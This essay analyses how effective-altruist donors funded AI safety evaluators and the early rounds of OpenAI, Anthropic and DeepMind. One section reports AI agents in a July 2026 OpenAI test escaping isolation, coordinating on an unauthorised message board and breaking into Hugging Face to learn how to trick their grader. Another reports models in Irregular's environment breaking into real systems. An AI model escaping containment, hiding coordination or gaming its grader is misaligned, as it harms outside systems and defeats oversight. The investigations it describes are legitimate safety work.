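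FAR.AI, founded in 2022, looks for weaknesses in AI models and runs workshops for researchers from laboratories, universities and governments. In January 2026 it announced that funders had committed more than $30 million the previous year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI says having diverse funders makes it more resilient.

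The funding looks less diverse by amount. A September 2025 grant record, which Longterm Wiki copied from Coefficient's site, shows 28.7 million dollars over three years from Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI. If the copy is accurate and FAR.AI counted the whole grant, one donor provided roughly nine-tenths of the money or more. One of the other four, the Georgetown centre, has also had support from Coefficient. Todd wrote that grantees often get 80 per cent of their money from Good Ventures, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation", and FAR.AI's share from one donor seems to be even higher.

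Epoch AI collects data on AI progress and builds tests of what models can do. It publishes the dates and amounts of the larger donations it receives. Coefficient gave it 47.8 million dollars between June 2022 and October 2026, including 22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with stated amounts on Epoch AI's *Funders* page come to about 2.2 million, more than half of it from Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient therefore supplied about 96 per cent of the total from donations with stated amounts.

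Epoch also sells its services, at prices meant to match those of industry consultants. It developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI, and it has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It does not publish what these companies paid, though it says grants and donations make up most of its funding. These contracts show some commercial demand for good tests, but Coefficient argues that there is little commercial incentive to produce public data about AI progress. This seems right, since a company that pays for a benchmark has no particular reason to pay for statistics its competitors can read for free.

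Epoch is somewhat hard to classify as a safety organisation. It takes no position on whether AI progress is good, and it accepts that many of its projects may help advance AI. The users of its data include investors as well as safety researchers and governments.

### Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. It started in May 2023 with eight people. Three people whom the funding platform Manifund had trusted to give out money directed $335,000 to Apollo between August and December that year, according to the forum post *Regranting in 2026*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $882,000 in 2023, according to McAleese. Apollo has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

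That early funding makes Apollo EA-linked in the broad sense, and it paid for the kind of work that is hardest to explain by customer demand.

The Center for AI Safety does research and policy work, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, also advises xAI. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $4 million in April 2023. By the end of 2024 it had stopped giving, according to Todd, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $1.1 million to the centre and $1.6 million to its political arm. Todd thought both could use more money. Judged by its funding, the centre therefore moved from the narrow definition to the broad one in under two years, while doing much the same work.

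The last two columns of the table below are based only on funding, because it is harder to establish which leaders would call themselves effective altruists.

| Organisation | Work for or with developers | Main known funders (US dollars) | EA-linked, narrow | EA-linked, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Risk assessments with five developers, reviews of safety reports | Audacious Project, about 17m (2024); Survival and Flourishing Fund, 325,000 (2023); many others, amounts unpublished | No such funder on its list | Yes |
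| Redwood Research | Research on controlling untrustworthy models, incident investigation | Open Philanthropy, 9.4m (2021) and 10.7m (2022); Coefficient Giving, a reported 36m (by September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Research on weaknesses in models, workshops | Open Philanthropy, a reported 28.7m over three years (2025); Schmidt Sciences and others | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks and evaluations for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | Coefficient Giving, 47.8m (2022–2026) | Yes | Yes |
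| Apollo Research | Tests for scheming | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 882,000 (2023); through Manifund, 335,000 (2023) | Not established | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and policy; its director advises xAI | Open Philanthropy, 4m (2023); Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2.7m including its political arm (2024) | In 2023, but not at the end of 2024 | Yes |

All six organizations are EA-linked in the broad sense, a category that includes both METR, which has more than a dozen named donors, and Epoch, which has one major donor.

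### When donors disappeared

The collapse of FTX is the closest the field has come to an experiment in losing a funder. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, and McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety by August. The largest AI safety grant he mentions is $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant called Elicit. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about when they expect advanced AI, received $250,000. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many recipients had to return money received in the previous three months.

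AI Impacts received 341,000 dollars from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, and Ought has also received money from the fund. Five of the six organisations in the table, all but Apollo, existed in some form when FTX collapsed, and all five survived. Epoch and the Center for AI Safety got 6.9 million and 4 million dollars from Open Philanthropy the following April, FAR.AI got 460,000 in July, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the team that became METR. These grants do not show that any of the five had lost FTX money. But after the field lost FTX, one of its largest donors, most of the money that kept it going came from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

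This is good evidence that EA-linked donors can replace one another, but poor evidence about what would happen without any of them, because two remained. The Future Fund had also been giving for only a few months, so few organisations can have come to rely on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, so anyone who started paying for AI safety in 2023 may have been reacting to that rather than to the fund's collapse.

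By the end of 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of AI safety work. Todd, who had just advised on a grant round for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that the affected organisations had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave over $19 million, but funding gaps remained, including a serious shortfall at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong.

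Todd was trying to persuade readers to donate, and his numbers are rough, but what he described is what we would expect if few donors outside EA were ready to take over. The Center for AI Safety kept going, but with Tallinn's money. Todd expected the most urgent gaps to be better covered within a couple of years as AI safety became more mainstream, which would make the dependence he described temporary.

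When one grantmaker has most of the money, its mistakes affect the whole field. Coefficient admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. It was glad that a small independent fund had been paying for some of this research in the meantime. It also says that many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. By the figures above, Epoch gets well over half of its money from one source.

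### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when the AI agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood, to study why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the study with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on a contract with METR.

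The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They wanted to trick the program that graded them, and they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

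OpenAI paid neither METR nor Redwood for the outside inquiry into why its models had misbehaved in its most serious known accident. It provided free use of its models, worth about 400,000 dollars, but the two organisations' donors in effect paid for the investigators' time, which was much of the cost. Redwood's donations come largely from Coefficient.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that CrowdStrike, a large commercial security company, helped check OpenAI's understanding of what had happened. CrowdStrike does not need EA money, but OpenAI gave the question of what the agents were trying to do to two organisations with roots in EA. This is roughly what the timing view predicts, although OpenAI's choice of investigators does not show that nobody else could have done the work.

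OpenAI's terms limited what the investigators could say more than money did. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general account of the terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem as outside the scope. METR believes OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

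METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. A reader of the *Brief independent investigation* post on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American plane crash investigators get, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since listed what a thorough investigation would need, including running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data.

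Philanthropy can free an evaluator from needing a developer's fees, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to its models. That would be true of METR whether Coefficient provided all of its funding or none.

Stan raises a different concern, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Berger told Semafor in September 2026 that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan's concern is fair for future grants, but Moskovitz made the fortune behind Coefficient from Facebook and the software company Asana.

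### Evaluators with paying customers

The clearest commercial alternative is Irregular, an Israeli company that tests whether AI models can help with cyberattacks. Dan Lahav, formerly of IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. They first met at debating championships, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In September 2025 Irregular announced $80 million from investors led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, more than four times what METR got from the Audacious Project.

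Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular reports millions in annual revenue and says its work "is not about governance or theory".

So by 2023 it was possible to start an external evaluator as a business, and by 2025 investors were eager to fund it. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the AI department at another startup, told CNBC that companies want outside testers because they do not want to grade their own work. According to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, he named Irregular, METR and Apollo among the few organisations with the skills to do it. But Holmes describes developers hiring Irregular to test how people might use a model for cyberattacks or fraud. Every large company already pays to protect itself against those,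 so Irregular's success is weaker evidence that anyone would pay for tests of scheming.

Irregular also has an indirect link to EA. It says a paper it wrote with RAND on preventing the theft of AI models helped set its field's agenda, and Open Philanthropy supported RAND's work on that subject. Irregular would very likely exist without this link.

In the summer of 2026, a fault in Irregular's testing environment gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google access to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Irregular told all four developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The cases became public one at a time, ending with Google's in September. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a journalist asked Irregular on 7 August, when only three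 cases were public, whether there were others, and that its spokesperson would not go into details. If Constantin's dates are right, Irregular already knew about Google's case by then.

Irregular's silence is not quite comparable with METR's long public report on Hugging Face, since METR was investigating somebody else's accident and Irregular was being asked about its own. METR also keeps some of its dealings with laboratories confidential. But Irregular had a reason for silence that METR did not, because the companies it would have exposed were its customers. The affair does not seem to have put investors off. In late September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was seeking new money at more than three times its valuation of a year earlier.

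## Effective-altruist money in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

Donations can keep an evaluator going, but training frontier models costs billions, which no EA-linked donor could fund for long. EA money mattered to OpenAI and Anthropic at the start. One EA-linked grant made up a little over a fifth of all donations to OpenAI's non-profit, and EA-linked investors supplied at least 70 per cent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised.

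### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's account of the grant, says the larger proposal was Open Philanthropy's idea.

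Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about what the money would buy. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few groups outside universities and government that were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description, largely because its technical advisers did. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a partnership would make safety research more respectable and give safety researchers somewhere to work. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research. He and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance.

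OpenAI initially believed that distributing AI widely would make it safer, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

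This grant was very large for AI safety in 2017. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the sum was nominal for OpenAI and that the two sides were exchanging endorsements. This was a reasonable guess, because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch.

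Most of that billion never arrived. OpenAI (2024) says that its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. According to TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI funding controversy*, tax filings show a total of $133.2 million through 2021. Open Philanthropy's share of that total is about 23 per cent. The EA-linked share in the broad sense is somewhat higher, since Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, was also a major donor.

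### Would OpenAI have managed without it?

OpenAI was more than a year old when the grant came, so EA money did not create it. Moskovitz, whose foundation supplied the money, puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". He thinks OpenAI would probably have set up its for-profit arm and raised money from investors a little earlier than 2019, or that the other early donors might have given more. He remembers Altman's approach as a friendly invitation to join in, without pressure to close a deal.

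It now looks doubtful that other donors would have given more. Musk testified that he had been giving $5 million a quarter, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances*, but he suspended these donations in 2017. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* quotes Altman recalling "an extremely short runway of cash". If Open Philanthropy paid $10 million of its grant that year, it provided about a fifth of the total. It is more plausible that OpenAI would have turned to investors earlier, though it's hard to see how that would have helped safety.

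A critic on the EA Forum compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract serious investment. Applied to the $133 million in donations, this gives OpenAI about a 74 per cent chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.99¹³³), or about 64 per cent without Open Philanthropy's $30 million (1 − 0.99¹⁰³). Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad because investors will back a good team based on smaller results. The 1 per cent is also invented, and a lower figure would make the grant look more important. But even on the critic's assumptions, OpenAI would more likely than not have succeeded without the grant.

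### What the board seat achieved

After Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI announced that the board's four members were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Altman and Karnofsky. One of four seats was a lot of formal influence for the money. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Forum users later asked Moskovitz much the same question. He was unsure what he could legally share, but said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and that influence on a board is hard to establish in any case. Another user had heard secondhand of good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept from being made public.

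This is weak evidence for a $30 million grant justified entirely by the partnership. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI's safety work began before the board seat. Amodei and Christiano already worked there, and OpenAI had itself sought funding for safety research. Because both men had close ties to EA, this reduces the grant's importance more than EA's.

Karnofsky gave up the seat after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, later served on the board, and in November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. The directors complained that Altman had not been candid with them, and they needed the vote of Adam D'Angelo, who has no known EA ties, so it is doubtful that the firing was an EA coup, as many people in Silicon Valley believed. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not uphold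 its decision once the staff and investors had sided with him, and he was back within days.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 after disagreements about how to build AI, and launched Anthropic with several colleagues four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first big funding round, a $124 million Series A, in 2021. Business Standard's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* reports that the round valued Anthropic at $461 million.

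Tallinn had got to know Dario Amodei through the EA community. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that people familiar with Tallinn's investment told CNBC he did not expect to make money from it. It also says Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, but he told the New York Times that "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety", which sounds like the couple's own investment. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes that statement and the newspaper's report that Moskovitz served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested tens of millions of dollars, but he falls outside even the broad definition of EA-linked.

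In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in its Series B. Bankman-Fried led the round, and his exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for non-voting shares. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, also invested. *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes it as led by effective altruists. FTX went bankrupt seven months after the round. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares for at least $884 million to repay customers, so the largest EA-linked stake in Anthropic is no longer connected to EA.

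No public source divides the Series A by investor, so the EA-linked share can only be estimated as a range. The low estimates in the table include only FTX's $500 million. They are certainly too low, because they leave out Tallinn, who led the Series A. The high estimates include all the money in both rounds except $20 million for Schmidt, the least that "tens of millions" can mean.

| Date | Total raised | EA-linked share |
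|---|---|---|
| May 2021, after the Series A | $124 million | Up to 84% |
| April 2022, after the Series B | $704 million | 71–97% |
| May 2023, after a round led by Spark Capital | $1.15 billion | 43–59% |
| February 2024, with commitments from Amazon, Google and Menlo Ventures | $8 billion | 6–9% |
| June 2026 | $141.1 billion | 0.4–0.5% |
| November 2026, after the stock market listing | About $246 billion | 0.2–0.3% |

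The steepest fall came in the year Anthropic raised $7.3 billion in five deals. Amazon and Google had committed most of that money, according to OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.’s Hottest Start-Ups* (2024). The June 2026 total comes from Anthropic's prospectus, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The last row adds the $79.4 billion that Anthropic expected from selling shares to the public and $26 billion that seven technology companies agreed to invest at the same price. The $79.4 billion figure is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

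The first investors own more than these percentages suggest, because they bought when the company was cheap. Tallinn's stake is not public, but CNBC's reporting suggests he could gain tens of billions of dollars. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, $20 billion would be a little over 1 per cent of the company. By comparison, Amazon owns 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

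### Could Anthropic have raised the money elsewhere?

Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* reports that venture capital firms turned Anthropic down for years because they feared that its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over commercialisation made it a bad bet. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Spark Capital became the first venture capital firm to lead a round. Spark invested at the urging of one partner, Yasmin Razavi, when several other firms were more interested in OpenAI. For its first two years, Anthropic therefore seems to have had little access to the usual start-up funding, at least on the terms its founders wanted.

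Anthropic's founders would very likely have found other investors if they had promised a product sooner and given investors more control. Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team and a team studying scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training, and few people had comparable experience. Schmidt's investment also shows that a rich technologist did not need to be an effective altruist to back the company.

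The second round would have been harder to replace than the first. A group of wealthy individuals could plausibly have put together $124 million without Tallinn. It is much harder to think of who else, in the spring of 2022, would have paid half a billion dollars for non-voting shares in a company that had not yet released a product. Without FTX or a replacement, Anthropic would have had $204 million to last until May 2023. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, and Amazon first invested that September. With less than a third of the money, Anthropic might have released a weaker model or released it later, and Amazon might have been less interested.

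So the most likely alternative is probably a smaller Anthropic that depended earlier on a large technology company. The founders had their aims before anyone invested, since they had already fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. But investors who had votes and wanted a normal profit could have weakened those aims. Anthropic evidently worried about this even once money was plentiful. According to one of Newcomer's sources, it told investors that it wanted to keep every venture firm below 2 per cent so that none had too much control.

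### The founders and effective altruism

If the founders supplied Anthropic's aims, their ties to effective altruism matter. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. The New Indian Express reports that rationalism and effective altruism both shaped his thinking. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th to sign the pledge and was once married to William MacAskill. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

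In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed sympathy for some of EA's ideas but would not call himself an effective altruist, according to The New Indian Express. When Wired asked his sister Daniela, the company's president, about EA in early 2025, she said she was no expert on it, did not identify with the term and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, "but it's not a theme of the organization".

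Many effective altruists were annoyed. A popular post on the EA Forum called it dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties, and listed the pledges, the early investors and senior staff's past jobs at EA organisations. Someone pointed out that the couple's 2017 wedding page had described them both as excited about effective altruism, which started a long argument over whether quoting it was unfair. The most sensible reply came from an Anthropic employee who identifies with EA, and who thought that Anthropic is far closer to EA than almost any other large company but far less close than actual EA organisations, and that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

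Anthropic has understandable reasons to want some distance from effective altruism. Its largest early investor went to prison for fraud. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and that September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. The day after the company's shares began trading, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the listing had enriched employees who were openly or quietly effective altruists, or at least curious about the movement.

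Whether people call themselves effective altruists is poor evidence of whether the ideas influenced them, and in this case there is a long record of influence. By the definitions used so far, Anthropic is EA-linked in the broad sense because of Tallinn. Whether it is EA-linked in the narrow sense depends on whether Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, since the Amodeis do not identify with the movement.

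### Who controls Anthropic now

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no ordinary votes. Control belongs mainly to the seven co-founders, who are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They run Founder LLC, which holds one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to *Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?*, a Financial Express article that cites the amended prospectus. The founders also have about 1.7 billion ordinary shares together, including some options and shares that Dario Amodei votes on others' behalf. These were worth about $141 billion at the listing price of $83. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity.

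Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to make sure that the company's directors weigh the public interest as well as profit. The Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Of all the parts of Anthropic, the Trust has had the plainest ties to EA. In early 2025 it had three members:

- Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism;
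- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director at GiveWell;
- Kanika Bahl, the head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported.

Shah and Bahl come from the part of EA that works on global health, so even then the Trust was not made up of people worried about AI catastrophe. Anthropic has since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, which further weakens the Trust's ties to EA. The prospectus calls for five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. In thezvi's view, the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

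The founders and employees acting together can also overrule the Trust, according to thezvi. The Trust's position would become stronger if the founders left. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears. Until then, how much Anthropic spends on safety, and what it gives up for safety, depends mostly on seven people who came from OpenAI. Tallinn and Moskovitz have very little formal say.

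### Did the money speed up the race?

Many people who worry about AI think this money did harm, because effective altruists who feared a race to build powerful AI funded two of the companies in it. The grant gave OpenAI funds and respectability when it was short of cash, and Anthropic's first two funding rounds turned a group of researchers into a serious competitor. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is now to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Its early investors feared something close to this. Moskovitz, who stands to make billions from the listing, has said publicly that he worries AI, including Anthropic's, is advancing too quickly for society to control.

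Dario Amodei replies that a safety-minded company at the frontier changes how the others behave. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) quotes a TIME interview in which he hoped Anthropic's presence would lead other organisations "to become more like us". This effect can justify the downsides only if the others follow, and the low safety grades of xAI and Meta suggest that some have not. Defenders can add that OpenAI and Google would have raced each other anyway.

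On the day of the listing, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, whatever the business or political pressure. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus commits Anthropic to less: the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow down further unless the whole industry does. Anthropic may be able to keep both commitments, but they would conflict if it needed a long delay and its competitors did not take one.

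Moskovitz doubts that the grant to OpenAI sped things up and hopes that his side's involvement slowed them down. If he is right that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, the grant did little harm, but nearly all of its value must then have come from the board seat, and there is little public evidence of what holding the seat achieved. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, by contrast, was hard to replace, so EA can take more of the credit for Anthropic's safety research and also more of the blame for an extra competitor. Arguing that another investor would have provided the money reduces the credit as well as the blame.

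The credit and the blame need not be equal, though. Without Anthropic, most of its founders would presumably have kept training large models at OpenAI, Google or a start-up with more conventional investors. AI might then have advanced almost as fast, but the founders might have had less say over how much of the work went into safety.

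## DeepMind's founders and the early rationalist contacts

DeepMind owes much less to effective altruism than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, about a year before the movement had a name, and Legg was already worried about the dangers of advanced AI. The rationalists did matter, because Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to their first big investor, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. But Thiel falls outside even the broad definition of EA-linked.

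### What Legg thought before DeepMind

Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, at a Swiss university in June 2008. In it he studied idealised agents that learn to do well in any environment a computer could simulate (Legg, 2008). He and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, defined an agent's intelligence as the reward it can expect across all such environments, with simpler ones counting for more. The definition does not require the agent's goals to be good for people. Most of the thesis is mathematics, but it ends by discussing the wider implications of superintelligent machines.

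Around the same time, Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog posts. As Legg understood him, Yudkowsky wanted to work out how to make AI reliably friendly to humans before building anything powerful. Legg expected this to fail because researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and would take longer to solve the problem than somebody else would take to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks. His own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. Most AI researchers he talked to about this thought the idea was nuts.

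The comments are undated, but they mention his thesis and his work on cognitive bias in financial markets. Legg described the same finance work to Despres in *Interview with Shane Legg*, where he also listed the safety of advanced AI among his interests, so the comments and the interview probably date from 2008 or 2009.

In 2009 Legg proposed an alternative to Yudkowsky's plan. An organisation would back several promising AGI teams, much as a venture capital firm does, and drop the ones that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team got close to AGI, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. DeepMind was one company rather than several competing teams, but it adopted the basic idea of working on safety while building the technology.

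By 2011 Legg ranked AI as the biggest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he still expected AGI around then. He also predicted that the serious study of AI risk would stay on the fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes. This prediction is close to the inevitability view, although Legg himself was an exception because he had started worrying much earlier.

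It is harder to say how independent of the rationalists Legg was. He vaguely remembered a talk Yudkowsky gave in New York around 2000, eight years before the thesis, in which Yudkowsky seemed to believe that the singularity, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, could happen within ten years. Legg had also won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a namesake of Yudkowsky's organisation in California. But he also criticised Yudkowsky's ideas, for instance telling him that his proposed measure of a mind's power didn't work because it would give a very simple program an enormous score on some easy problems. Legg has traced his forecast of 2028 to a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was neither a rationalist nor an effective altruist. We can't tell from this whether Legg would have worried about AI if he had never come across Yudkowsky.

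### The Singularity Summit

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. Ben Goertzel, Legg's former boss, wrote for the futurist think tank IEET that the Institute was consistently open to speakers who disagreed with it. Thiel helped pay for the event. A news report on an earlier Summit, reposted by Chess Daily News, called him "a principal backer", and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists him and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early field.

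Sebastian Mallaby describes the 2010 Summit in *The Infinity Machine*, his book about Hassabis and DeepMind. According to *Book Review*, a Substack review of the book, Legg and Hassabis went to America to look for seed money. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which follows a New York Times report, describes a party at Thiel's home. To get Thiel's attention there, Hassabis told him that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. The two accounts are consistent. Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor.

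Thiel does not seem to have invested in DeepMind for safety reasons. A second review of Mallaby's book, *Book review*, reports that he was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because so few people would have agreed with him. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

Tallinn, who did care about safety, invested later. A forum post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* implied that both men had invested from the start. Tallinn replied that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Google reportedly paid between about 400 million and 650 million dollars for DeepMind in 2014, so the fund's stake would have been worth about 4 million to 6.5 million. EA-linked investors mattered far more to Anthropic's first two funding rounds than to DeepMind's.

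### What future EA funders thought at the time

The people who later steered EA money towards AI were still unconvinced when DeepMind started. In June 2010, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) responded to readers who had asked whether to donate to the Singularity Institute. Its author knew about the subject only from LessWrong, one other blog and a conversation with the Institute's president. He was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought hard about how to do the most good. GiveWell was then learning about AI risk from the same people who would soon introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

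GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky was still sceptical in May 2011. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records him telling Tallinn that building safety tools so early was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, thought the Singularity Institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to the AI people eventually built. Tallinn answered that he put his chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared this to having a terminal disease, where trying something is better than waiting. He credited the Institute with alerting him to the problem, and knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted.

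Karnofsky's doubts were reasonable in 2011. In the emails that followed, he pointed out that people had written the best chess programs by hand, and that no program had learned to play as well from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, seven years after the company was founded and the same year Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

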